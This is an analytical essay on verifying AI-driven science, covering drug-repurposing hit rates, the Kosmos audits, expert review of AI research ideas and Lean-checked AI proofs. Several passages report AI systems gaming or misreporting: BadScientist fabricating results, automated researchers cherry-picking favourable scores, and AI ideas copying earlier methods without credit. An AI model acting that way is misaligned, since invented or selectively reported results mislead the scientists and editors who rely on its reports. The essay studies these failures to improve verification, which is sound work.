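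Later tests made a false positive less likely. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues' *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2026), the version in *Nature*, reports that experiments confirmed the effects of ripasudil and a second compound, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. In a 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues say the team also validated its findings in primary human cells, which come from donated tissue and usually behave more like cells in the body than long-established cell lines do.

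### What people contributed to Robin

Rodriques and colleagues overstate the case when they say that people carried out the physical experiments but that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven". People also chose the disease, looked up the doses and wrote detailed instructions for Finch. Ghareeb and colleagues say Finch relies heavily on such instructions. Robin had recommended testing phagocytosis with fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads instead because they were easier to obtain. This made the test quicker to run but less like the process in the eye.

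People also shaped the ranking. Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and another language model used their choices to write the judge's instructions. On average, about seven of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as expected by chance. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, but this consistency doesn't show that it was better at picking drugs that work.

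### How obvious the idea was

Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration because of their effect on phagocytosis. They acknowledge that others had suggested such drugs for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. But Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* quotes Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that "anyone in the field would have known about this being a meaningful hypothesis". Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, replied that people who call the idea obvious in retrospect at least find it believable, and that what matters is whether it helps patients.

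Most of what Robin proposed had appeared in earlier papers. A 2021 paper by Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann, cited in the Robin preprint, states in its title that blocking ROCK is enough to restore phagocytosis in pigment cells with a particular defect. Another paper, which Robin had found in its search, reported that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in sluggish pigment cells from human donors. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had tested ripasudil on pigment cells and discussed macular degeneration as background. *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, 2020) had already used this kind of test, screening drugs for their ability to increase phagocytosis in human pigment cells.

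Finnemann later became a co-author of the *Nature* paper, which makes the laboratory work more credible but also shows how close existing experts were to the idea. FutureHouse may well be right that nobody had proposed this use of ripasudil in print, but as with fish oil and Raynaud's, a new pairing can be a small step for a specialist. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist "largely straightforward", and for these drugs that seems right. KL001 has a better claim to novelty, because FutureHouse knew of no earlier proposal to improve phagocytosis through the cells' daily clock. But nobody has given KL001 to people, so it would need far more safety testing than ripasudil.

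### Hit rates and what to compare them with

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, King and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, for pairs of drugs that might work together against breast cancer. The drugs had to be approved for something other than cancer, and each pair had to affect MCF7, a breast cancer cell line, more than MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. Three of the first 12 pairs were more synergistic than the positive controls, combinations included to show what a success looks like. The team then gave GPT-4 these results and tested four more of its suggestions, three of which had positive synergy scores.

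The apparent rise from 25% to 75% is not good evidence that GPT-4 learned from the first round. The second round tested only four pairs and used an easier standard, a positive synergy score rather than beating the positive controls. The first-round figure is also imprecise, since three successes in 12 give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes using OpenAI's general-purpose models to design new proteins to bind chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and select candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), UA.News's summary of a *Nature* news report.

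| Source of the suggestions | What counted as a success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, fibrosis targets | Less scarring in liver organoids | 2 of 3 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs, first round | Inhibited leukaemia cells | 3 of 5 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs, second round | Inhibited leukaemia cells | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4, breast cancer pairs, first round | More synergy than the positive controls | 3 of 12 |
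| GPT-4, breast cancer pairs, second round | Positive synergy score | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, protein designs | Bound the target | About 11% |

The protein designs have the lowest hit rate in the table but may be the most impressive result. A random protein will almost never bind a chosen target, so a success rate of one in nine is strong evidence that the design process works. A laboratory can also make and test many designs at once, and needs only about nine on average to find a binder. Cancer cells in a dish are much easier to affect, because many drugs slow their growth at some dose, including any that poison cells in general. To find out whether Co-Scientist's leukaemia suggestions were better than chance, researchers would need to test drugs picked at random from the same list of 2,300 under the same conditions. If half of those also worked, Co-Scientist's three successes out of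 five would be unremarkable.

The success rates for leukaemia and fibrosis also depend partly on which suggestions the experts picked from the lists. An oncologist who discards 25 of 30 suggestions may remove most of the bad ones or some of the best.

### From a dish to a patient

A drug that binds its target may not affect a living cell or help a person, even if it helps cells, so developers use a series of proxies, each closer to the patient than the last. Steven Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated the time, cost and success rate of each stage from large drug companies' records. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the trade association BIO and two research firms, gives newer figures for time and success in the clinical stages. The table below uses BIO's figures where they exist and Paul and colleagues'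 for the rest. Costs are in 2008 dollars per candidate entering each stage and exclude the cost of failures.

| Stage | What it is meant to find out | Time | Cost | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and similar tests | Does anything act on the target? | 1 year | $1 million | 80% |
| Cell and early animal tests, while chemists improve the compound | Does it act in living tissue, at a usable dose? | 3.5 years | $12.5 million | 64% |
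| Animal safety tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 trial | Do people tolerate it? | 2.3 years | $15 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 trial | Are there signs that it helps patients? | 3.6 years | $40 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 trial | Does it help in a large, controlled comparison? | 3.3 years | $150 million | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 1.3 years | $40 million | 91% |

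Organoids are a middle step between ordinary cell tests and animal tests. They contain human cells in a more realistic arrangement than ordinary cell tests do, and the Stanford team got its answer in under four weeks. But drug companies have not used organoids long enough to know how well they predict the results of clinical trials.

Nearly every drug that enters a phase 1 trial has already done well in cells and animals, yet only about 8% win approval. Companies drop some for commercial reasons, but many turn out to be unsafe or ineffective. A repurposed drug such as vorinostat can often skip much of the early safety work. Even so, only about 15% of drugs that start phase 2 win approval, because phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients.

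The early tests are poor predictors partly because they leave out so much of what affects a drug in a patient. A drug in a dish reaches every cell at a dose the researcher chooses. Ripasudil eye drops treat the front of the eye, but a patient with macular degeneration would need enough of the drug to reach the retina at the back. The disease also develops over years, whereas Robin's test exposed cells to the drug for about four hours.

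A proxy can be misleading even when researchers measure it in patients. Pegcetacoplan slows the growth of damaged areas of the retina in advanced dry macular degeneration, and US regulators approved it on that basis in 2023. The European Medicines Agency refused approval in 2024 after reviewing the same trials, because slower growth had not led to a meaningful benefit for patients. Ripasudil's effect on phagocytosis is a much less direct indicator of a patient's sight than the size of the damaged area.

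Testing more candidates does surprisingly little to make up for a weak proxy. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, calculated that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and patients' outcomes by 0.1 can be worth more than testing ten times as many compounds. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a company tests N compounds and develops the one with the best laboratory result. If test results and benefits to patients both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them, the expected benefit of the chosen compound is

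r × m(N)

standard deviations above average, where m(N) is the expected highest score among N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 2.5 for 100 compounds and 3.2 for 1,000. With r = 0.3 and 1,000 compounds, the expected benefit is 0.97. With r = 0.4 and only 100 compounds, it is 1.00. A language model that supplied ten times as many plausible drugs would therefore help slightly less than this modest improvement in the test.

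In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted molecules from companies that specialise in AI. Between 80% and 90% had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% had passed phase 2, close to the industry's past average. The phase 2 figure comes from about ten drugs, so it could change a lot. These results are consistent with AI helping chemists make safer molecules without yet improving the choice of what those molecules should do.

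### Rentosertib in patients

The best-known drug of this kind is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive and usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. The software combined several kinds of machine learning, so the result is not a direct test of hypotheses from a language model. But rentosertib is much further along in development than the drugs from Co-Scientist or Robin.

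Zuojun Xu, Feng Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a phase 2a trial, a small early form of phase 2, designed mainly to assess safety. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. About 71% of patients on placebo and between 72% and 83% of those on the drug had side effects, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

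The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose as a single dose, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. This is the most encouraging result so far for a drug whose target and structure both came from AI, but the two groups' confidence intervals overlap, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that patients live with for years.

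Such a result can disappear in larger trials, as happened with another drug for the same disease. In a 12-week phase 2a trial of ziritaxestat in 23 patients, lung capacity rose by 8 millilitres with the drug and fell by 87 with placebo, a gap not much smaller than rentosertib's. Two phase 3 trials then enrolled about 1,300 patients. The investigators stopped both early in 2021 because ziritaxestat had not slowed the loss of lung capacity and more patients had died on the drug than on placebo.

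## Expert review of AI-written ideas and reports

Most AI-written research is never tested in patients or in a laboratory. Instead, an expert reads a proposal, a data analysis or a finished paper and decides whether to believe it. Reading takes hours, while a phase 3 trial takes years, so researchers would save a lot of time if expert judgement could replace some of the testing. Several groups have measured how reliable that judgement is, sometimes by carrying out the work the experts had judged.

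### The audit of Kosmos

Edison Scientific, a spin-out of the non-profit that built Robin, built Kosmos, which analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Its makers took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists marked 79.4% as supported, according to the *Kosmos* paper. The paper gives the breakdown of this figure only in percentages, but just one split of the 102 statements matches them.

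| Type of statement | How the evaluators checked it | Statements | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Wrote their own analysis of the same data | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | Searched for published evidence | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Read the report and judged the inference | 19 | 57.9% |

The evaluators did not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to find their own evidence. One statement reported a very strong correlation, in mice that researchers had kept warm, between a group of membrane fats and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The evaluator who redid the analysis found a weak correlation that was not statistically significant. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, an error that even an expert on carnosine could not have found by reading the statement alone.

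To judge interpretations, the evaluators assumed the report's results were correct and decided whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from them, without doing any analysis themselves. In one case, the same group of fats made up 31.0% of a larger class in cooled mice, 30.0% in warm mice and 30.6% in untreated mice. Kosmos inferred that the animals were remodelling their cell membranes to cope with the cold. The evaluator objected that the untreated mice fell in between and that such a small change might not protect a membrane.

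Kosmos's makers think interpretation scored lowest because the system confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noticed that it tends to overstate its claims. The 57.9% success rate comes from only 19 interpretations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The gap between interpretation and data analysis is still unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test). The 57.9% may also be too high, because a sound inference from a wrong result would have counted as supported.

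A conclusion usually depends on several statements. If it needs ten, and each is independently right 79.4% of the time, the chance that all ten hold is

0.794¹⁰ ≈ 0.10.

For all ten statements to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time. Errors are probably not independent, since one mixed-up table can make several statements wrong without affecting the rest, so the chance that all ten are right is likely higher than 10%. Some conclusions can also survive the loss of a supporting statement, but the reader has to find out which statements are wrong. Kosmos typically presents three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims, so at the audited rate about 15 to 20 claims in total would be wrong.

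Checking a *Kosmos* report costs more than producing it. Edison Scientific announced a price of $200 per run, which the company called heavily discounted. Each discovery in a report draws on eight or nine analyses or literature searches. The company assumes a scientist needs two hours for one data analysis, so redoing all the work behind a report's discoveries would take roughly 50 to 70 hours of skilled work.

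Scientists who worked with the company gave more favourable verdicts on whole reports. They estimated that a full run did the equivalent of six months of their own research, and they counted more valuable findings in longer runs. According to the announcement, however, longer runs are also more likely to pursue spurious correlations. The scientists judged the findings' value by reading them, before anyone had confirmed most of them in a laboratory.

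### An outside audit

Edison Scientific chose the three reports and organised the evaluation. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently tested Kosmos on three public datasets about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. It rebuilt Kosmos's analyses and compared each result with what randomly chosen genes would produce.

Kosmos had generated the hypothesis that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a gene that helps damaged cells stop dividing. The data covered four cell lines and showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction. About 76% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. Four cell lines are too few to confirm or refute the hypothesis, although Nusrat and Nusrat call it refuted. With only four, two rankings would match perfectly by chance, in the same or reverse order,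 one time in 12. An expert who noticed the sample size could have set the finding aside in a minute without running any code.

The second hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, whose activity before irradiation would predict the response of breast cancer cells. A third of random genes did at least as well as OGT. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but how strong the support is depends on how Kosmos found the gene. If it scanned 20,000 genes for the strongest correlations, about 78 would do as well as CDO1, so picking one of them would be weak evidence of a discovery. A fair test would need other cells, and Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data Kosmos had analysed.

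The third hypothesis was that 12 genes together could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, the genes' combined score ranked patients by time to recurrence somewhat better than chance (0.613, where chance is 0.5) and better than about 98% of random sets of 12 genes. But when measured by the size of the difference in risk, more than a third of random sets did at least as well. Nusrat and Nusrat reasonably leave this hypothesis undecided. Their audit used free data and simple statistics, so it cost much less than a laboratory experiment, but it could only reject weak claims, and stronger ones still needed to be tested on new data.

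### Whether the SOD2 finding was new

The audit measured whether statements were accurate, not whether they were new. Novelty matters most for one of the four discoveries that Edison Scientific presented as novel contributions, which concerns SOD2, an enzyme that protects cells from damage by reactive forms of oxygen. Kosmos concluded that people with more SOD2 in their blood may develop less fibrosis of the heart muscle.

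It reached this conclusion through Mendelian randomisation. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so if people with variants that raise the level of a protein have less disease, the protein may be protective. The measure of disease was T1 time, a proxy from heart scans that rises with fibrosis but also with swelling.

Other scientists had already documented SOD2's role in heart fibrosis in mice, and a 2023 genetic study of more than 41,000 people had linked the enzyme to the same measure from heart scans. Kosmos's makers cite that study and reply that it showed a correlation, whereas their analysis gives evidence of a cause. That distinction is fair, but the collaborators who supplied the research question were already preparing a paper based on the same causal method, and their instructions specified which statistical techniques and software packages Kosmos should use. The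 human analysis and Kosmos's analysis each identified 32 proteins, 31 of them the same, and both ranked SOD2 first.

This is good evidence that Kosmos can carry out a difficult analysis correctly, but it is a small step as a discovery. The technical paper groups it with results that add support to existing findings, which is more accurate than the announcement's description. Kosmos also made a more original suggestion, that a particular gene variant disrupts a site where a small regulatory molecule attaches to the SOD2 messenger RNA, but the site it named does not match any in the databases of predicted sites.

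### Research ideas before and after execution

The most direct way to measure the value of expert judgement is to have experts rate ideas, then carry out the ideas and have experts rate the results. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University did this in two linked experiments on language-model research.

For the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The team used a language model to rewrite all the proposals in a uniform format so that reviewers wouldn't recognise the author by style. Then 79 researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

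The reviewers gave AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility. The system had to generate many ideas to get this result, because only about 5% of the 4,000 on each topic were distinct from one another. The reviewers also often disagreed. When the team split them into two groups and compared the groups' best and worst ideas, agreement was about 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

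In the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI system and 19 from people. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. New reviewers then rated the papers, again without knowing whether the ideas came from the AI system or from people.

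| Source of the idea | Overall score as a proposal | Overall score as a finished project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 5.4 | 3.4 | −2.0 |
| Human researchers | 4.6 | 4.0 | −0.6 |

The AI ideas' scores also fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. Scores may have fallen overall partly because reviewers judge a finished paper more strictly than a proposal, but the same standards applied to both groups. The human ideas also didn't benefit from their authors' enthusiasm, because other people carried them out too. The AI ideas had scored higher as proposals but lost their lead once reviewers could see weak results and missing comparisons.

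The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but 43 projects are too few to establish that they were better. The evidence is stronger that the proposals' scores were biased in favour of AI. A research group that funded the highest-scoring proposals would have chosen too many AI ideas. Avoiding that mistake meant carrying out the ideas, which took more than 4,300 hours in the second experiment. Each idea took about 200 times as long to carry out as a proposal took to review in the first experiment, which was about half an hour.

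Stronger models may well propose better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but they may also write more persuasive proposals. Higher scores from reviewers would therefore not be enough to tell whether the ideas themselves had improved.

### Searching for copied ideas

Reviewers who rate an idea as novel may not know where it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to look for matching earlier work. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the original papers' authors to confirm the matches.

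The change of instructions probably explains much of the contrast with the first Stanford experiment, because reviewers rely largely on memory when they score novelty but search when they have to find a source. The 24% is best read as a minimum, since even a careful search can miss a source. Most of the remaining documents also resembled earlier work to some degree.

This search took about one specialist for every four documents, plus the time of the people whose work might have been copied. Gupta and Pruthi found that automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for it. Such tools are good at finding copied wording, but a language model can describe an old method in entirely new words. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) evaluated an early version of the AI Scientist, an automated research system, and found that its own novelty check also failed. The check accepted training a model on very small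 batches of data as a new idea, although this is a standard technique.

Even specialists can nearly miss a source. Scientific American describes researchers who used an AI system to work on a cryptographic problem. Just before they posted the result, one of them, Ananth, remembered seeing the proposed scheme before. Another group had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. The new work still contributed a proof that the scheme offered stronger security than anyone had shown. Ananth's memory kept the team from claiming too much, since a computer check of the security proof would not have revealed the earlier publication.

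### Reviewers and unsound papers

AI-written papers have begun to pass peer review. In 2025 the makers of the AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and they then withdrew it as planned. The company Intology said that a paper by its rival system, Zochi, had passed review for the main proceedings of another leading conference, but Scientific American notes that people verified the results before submission and corresponded with the reviewers.

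Acceptance shows that a few reviewers found a paper good enough, which is weak evidence that it is correct. The University of British Columbia's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) says that the AI Scientist sometimes produced underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations. In one example from its makers, it credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook author instead of the two scientists who introduced it in 1997. A knowledgeable reader can catch this kind of error quickly, but invented results are much harder to spot.

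*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that wrote papers without running any experiments. The system made up results and used tricks such as reporting implausibly large improvements or comparing a method only with weak rivals. AI reviewers accepted as many as 82% of the papers produced with one of these tricks. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still recommended accepting it. When asked specifically to detect fabrication, the reviewers did little better than chance.

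An editor learns almost nothing from such a reviewer's acceptance. Even if the reviewer accepted every sound paper, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a paper was sound by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2. Ding and colleagues cite a similar failure in chemistry, where developers of the ChemCrow system found that GPT-4, used as a judge, could not reliably tell correct answers from flawed ones.

AI reviewers in 2025 also missed most honest mistakes. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so an editor would have had to check about 16 warnings to find one match. Some of the other warnings may have been right, because nobody has a complete list of the errors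 in a paper. Newer models are considerably more capable and probably do better on both measures.

Human reviewers also have a poor record of finding flaws. In a 1998 experiment at the *British Medical Journal*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two, and 16% found none. The experiment is old and used a paper written by people, but the limits it exposed come from human attention and have little to do with who wrote the text. AI writing could make flaws harder to find by removing the clumsy prose and careless formatting that once led reviewers to look more closely.

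### Tracing claims and rerunning analyses

AI-written reports can be easier to check than most human papers. Every statement in a Kosmos report links either to the code that produced it or to a published source, so a reader who doubts a number can open the analysis without writing to the author and hoping for a reply. The audit did not measure how much time the links save, because the evaluators worked without them, but checking the linked analysis must often be much quicker than redoing it from scratch.

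A full record also exposes problems that a summary would hide. While working on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos tested whether a group of five genes contained more targets of certain regulatory proteins than expected. It searched at least five databases and based part of its explanation on one match, with a p-value of 0.042. With five independent tests, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time. A reader who knows statistics can spot this problem in a few minutes, but only because the record lists the databases Kosmos searched.

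*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied automated research systems that made mistakes such as choosing the most favorable result after seeing the test scores. An AI auditor detected these mistakes far better when it had the code and the logs of the whole process than when it had only the finished paper. Journals that want to catch selective reporting should therefore ask for the logs of failed runs as well as the final code.

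Agents can now do some of this checking themselves, including much of the routine work of getting someone else's code to run. CORE-Bench, a set of tasks from Princeton University, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. In 2024 the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed 78%, which rose to 95% after the Princeton researchers corrected errors in the automatic grading.

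Rerunning the same code will also repeat its mistakes, such as Kosmos's mix-up of the mice. The evaluator found that error by writing a separate analysis, and an agent could do the same. Such checks are still uncommon inside automated research systems. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that repeat their own research cycle without human help, but seven of them only rerun experiments mechanically.

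Replication in the stricter sense means testing a claim on new data. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes reproducible research, developed the benchmark ReplicatorBench to test whether agents can do this in the social and behavioural sciences. The agent has to register a plan in advance, carry it out and interpret the result. Some of the claims in the benchmark failed when human researchers tried to replicate them, so an agent can't score well by confirming everything. In the first tests, agents were fairly good at designing and running the analyses but struggled to find new data, and better programming skills will not help much when nobody has collected a second dataset.

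| Form of review | Errors it often finds | Errors it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Overstated conclusions, tiny samples, wrong citations | Mixed-up data, invented results, unreported analyses |
| Searching earlier work | Copied ideas, results that are already known | Sources that use different terms, new ideas that do not work |
| Rerunning the original code | Invented or wrongly copied numbers | Mistakes in the code |
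| Writing a new analysis of the same data | Coding mistakes, results that depend on one statistical choice | Patterns that exist only in that dataset |
| Carrying out the idea or collecting new data | Chance findings, ideas that fail in practice | Results that are true but unimportant |

Finding the last of these errors still requires an expert reader. Kosmos's makers say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, and that specialists need a great deal of time to pick out the valuable discoveries. In mathematics and programming, a computer can at least check whether a claim is accurate.

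## Computer-checked proofs and programs

Mathematics has the most reliable check of any field, because a computer can test every step of a proof. The most widely used tool is Lean, a programming language in which people and now AI systems write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In autumn 2026, AI companies released hundreds of new results, some solving famous problems. Mathematicians accepted several of them within days, long before anyone understood the arguments.

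### How a proof checker works

A formal proof is a list of statements. Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that each one must be an axiom (an assumption accepted at the start) or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, if the list already contains "A" and "A implies B", the next statement may be "B". A program can check that a statement obeys this rule, whatever A and B mean.

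Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. Large, complicated programs, including language models, can search for a proof by any method. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step of the proof. A mistake in the search program can waste time, but it can't get a false step past a sound kernel. Readers therefore don't have to trust the proof's author or read the proof, though they do need to confirm that the author hasn't added an axiom or left a gap, both of which Lean can list.

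A proof checker has a false positive rate close to zero. If only 1% of an AI system's proofs are valid and the checker wrongly accepts one in a million invalid proofs, more than 99.9% of the proofs that pass are valid. In the earlier example, only 14% of the hypotheses that passed the single conventional test were true.

The largest proof to go through this process came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean with no explanatory paper. He had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks run that day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel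 accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the result. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several proof-checking kernels written in different programming languages had accepted it. Separately written kernels are unlikely to share a bug, so checking a proof with several of them comes close to the independent testing that is hard to arrange in other sciences.

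### The cost of finding and checking a proof

A written version of Alpöge's proof would fill about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). At ten minutes a page, one person would need 10,000 hours to read it, or about five years of full-time work. Alpöge spent months working with Claude to find the proof, according to press reports summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

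Other proofs took much less effort to find. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) notes that the company did not say what it spent on problems it failed to solve. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a comment in which OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged such failures. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the cost per proof would be closer to $20,000. But if every attempt must end in a Lean proof, the failures use only computing time, because nobody has to read them to find out they are wrong.

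On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 papers and said its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, such as dividing a network in two to cut as many links as possible, even slightly improving on the best standard approximation is NP-hard. This means no efficient method exists unless a huge class of apparently difficult problems can also be solved efficiently.

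In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was confident in the proof because it came with a Lean certificate, although apparently no one yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI model, but she could still see that the proof relied on a completely new construction. Without the certificate, specialists might have needed months to decide whether such a paper was worth the effort.

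Many of the other results in the collection had no certificate. OpenAI warned in its own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Readers have to check those papers themselves, and an error in any line may be hard to notice when the argument is fluent.

Translating a proof into a formal language used to be a research project in itself, as the history of the Hirsch conjecture shows. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. Warren Hirsch suggested that a polytope with n faces in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. For example, a cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture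 in 2010 with a counterexample in a higher dimension.

Allamigeon, Canu and Strub later confirmed a counterexample of this kind by machine in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023). They wrote an algorithm in Coq, another proof checker, to compute the shape's corners and edges, and had to prove the algorithm correct.

Mathematicians had meanwhile turned to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in n and d always limits the diameter. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls posing it in 2010 to an online group of mathematicians, who could neither prove nor disprove it. OpenAI released a disproof, with a Lean certificate, on 24 November 2026. No computer could list the corners of the new counterexamples. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts cites an AI model's estimate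 that the smallest has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Lean only has to check the reasoning about these shapes, so their size doesn't matter. Huiberts, who studies optimisation, accepted the result because of the certificate, without having looked at the proof.

### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. For example, if the conditions in a definition contradict each other, no object can meet the definition. Every statement about all objects that meet it is then true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of any such statement.

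Torres summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed asking about a Lean proof. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Does it prove that formal statement and not some other one? Does the proof pass only because of a bug in the kernel? Machines can do nearly all the work of answering the last three. The first was also easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted a formal version in Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

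The first question was much harder to answer for OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and giving it a rigorous mathematical basis is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed the proof before its release. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that, as of 3 November, they were checking that the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

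Douglas and colleagues reported in their statement of 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak". It did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Such a theorem asserts that something with certain properties exists, and if the list of properties is too short, something else may fit it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Lean would have accepted the weaker theorem too, so only people who knew the physics could have noticed the gap. Those experts agreed on what they meant by Yang–Mills theory, but few questions about the safety of an AI system have such a settled meaning.

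The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who thought of it first. Moshkovitz similarly complained that the citations in the Unique Games paper were often irrelevant and confusing. Assigning credit requires someone who knows the literature to search it, as does recognizing when AI-written research ideas copy existing methods.

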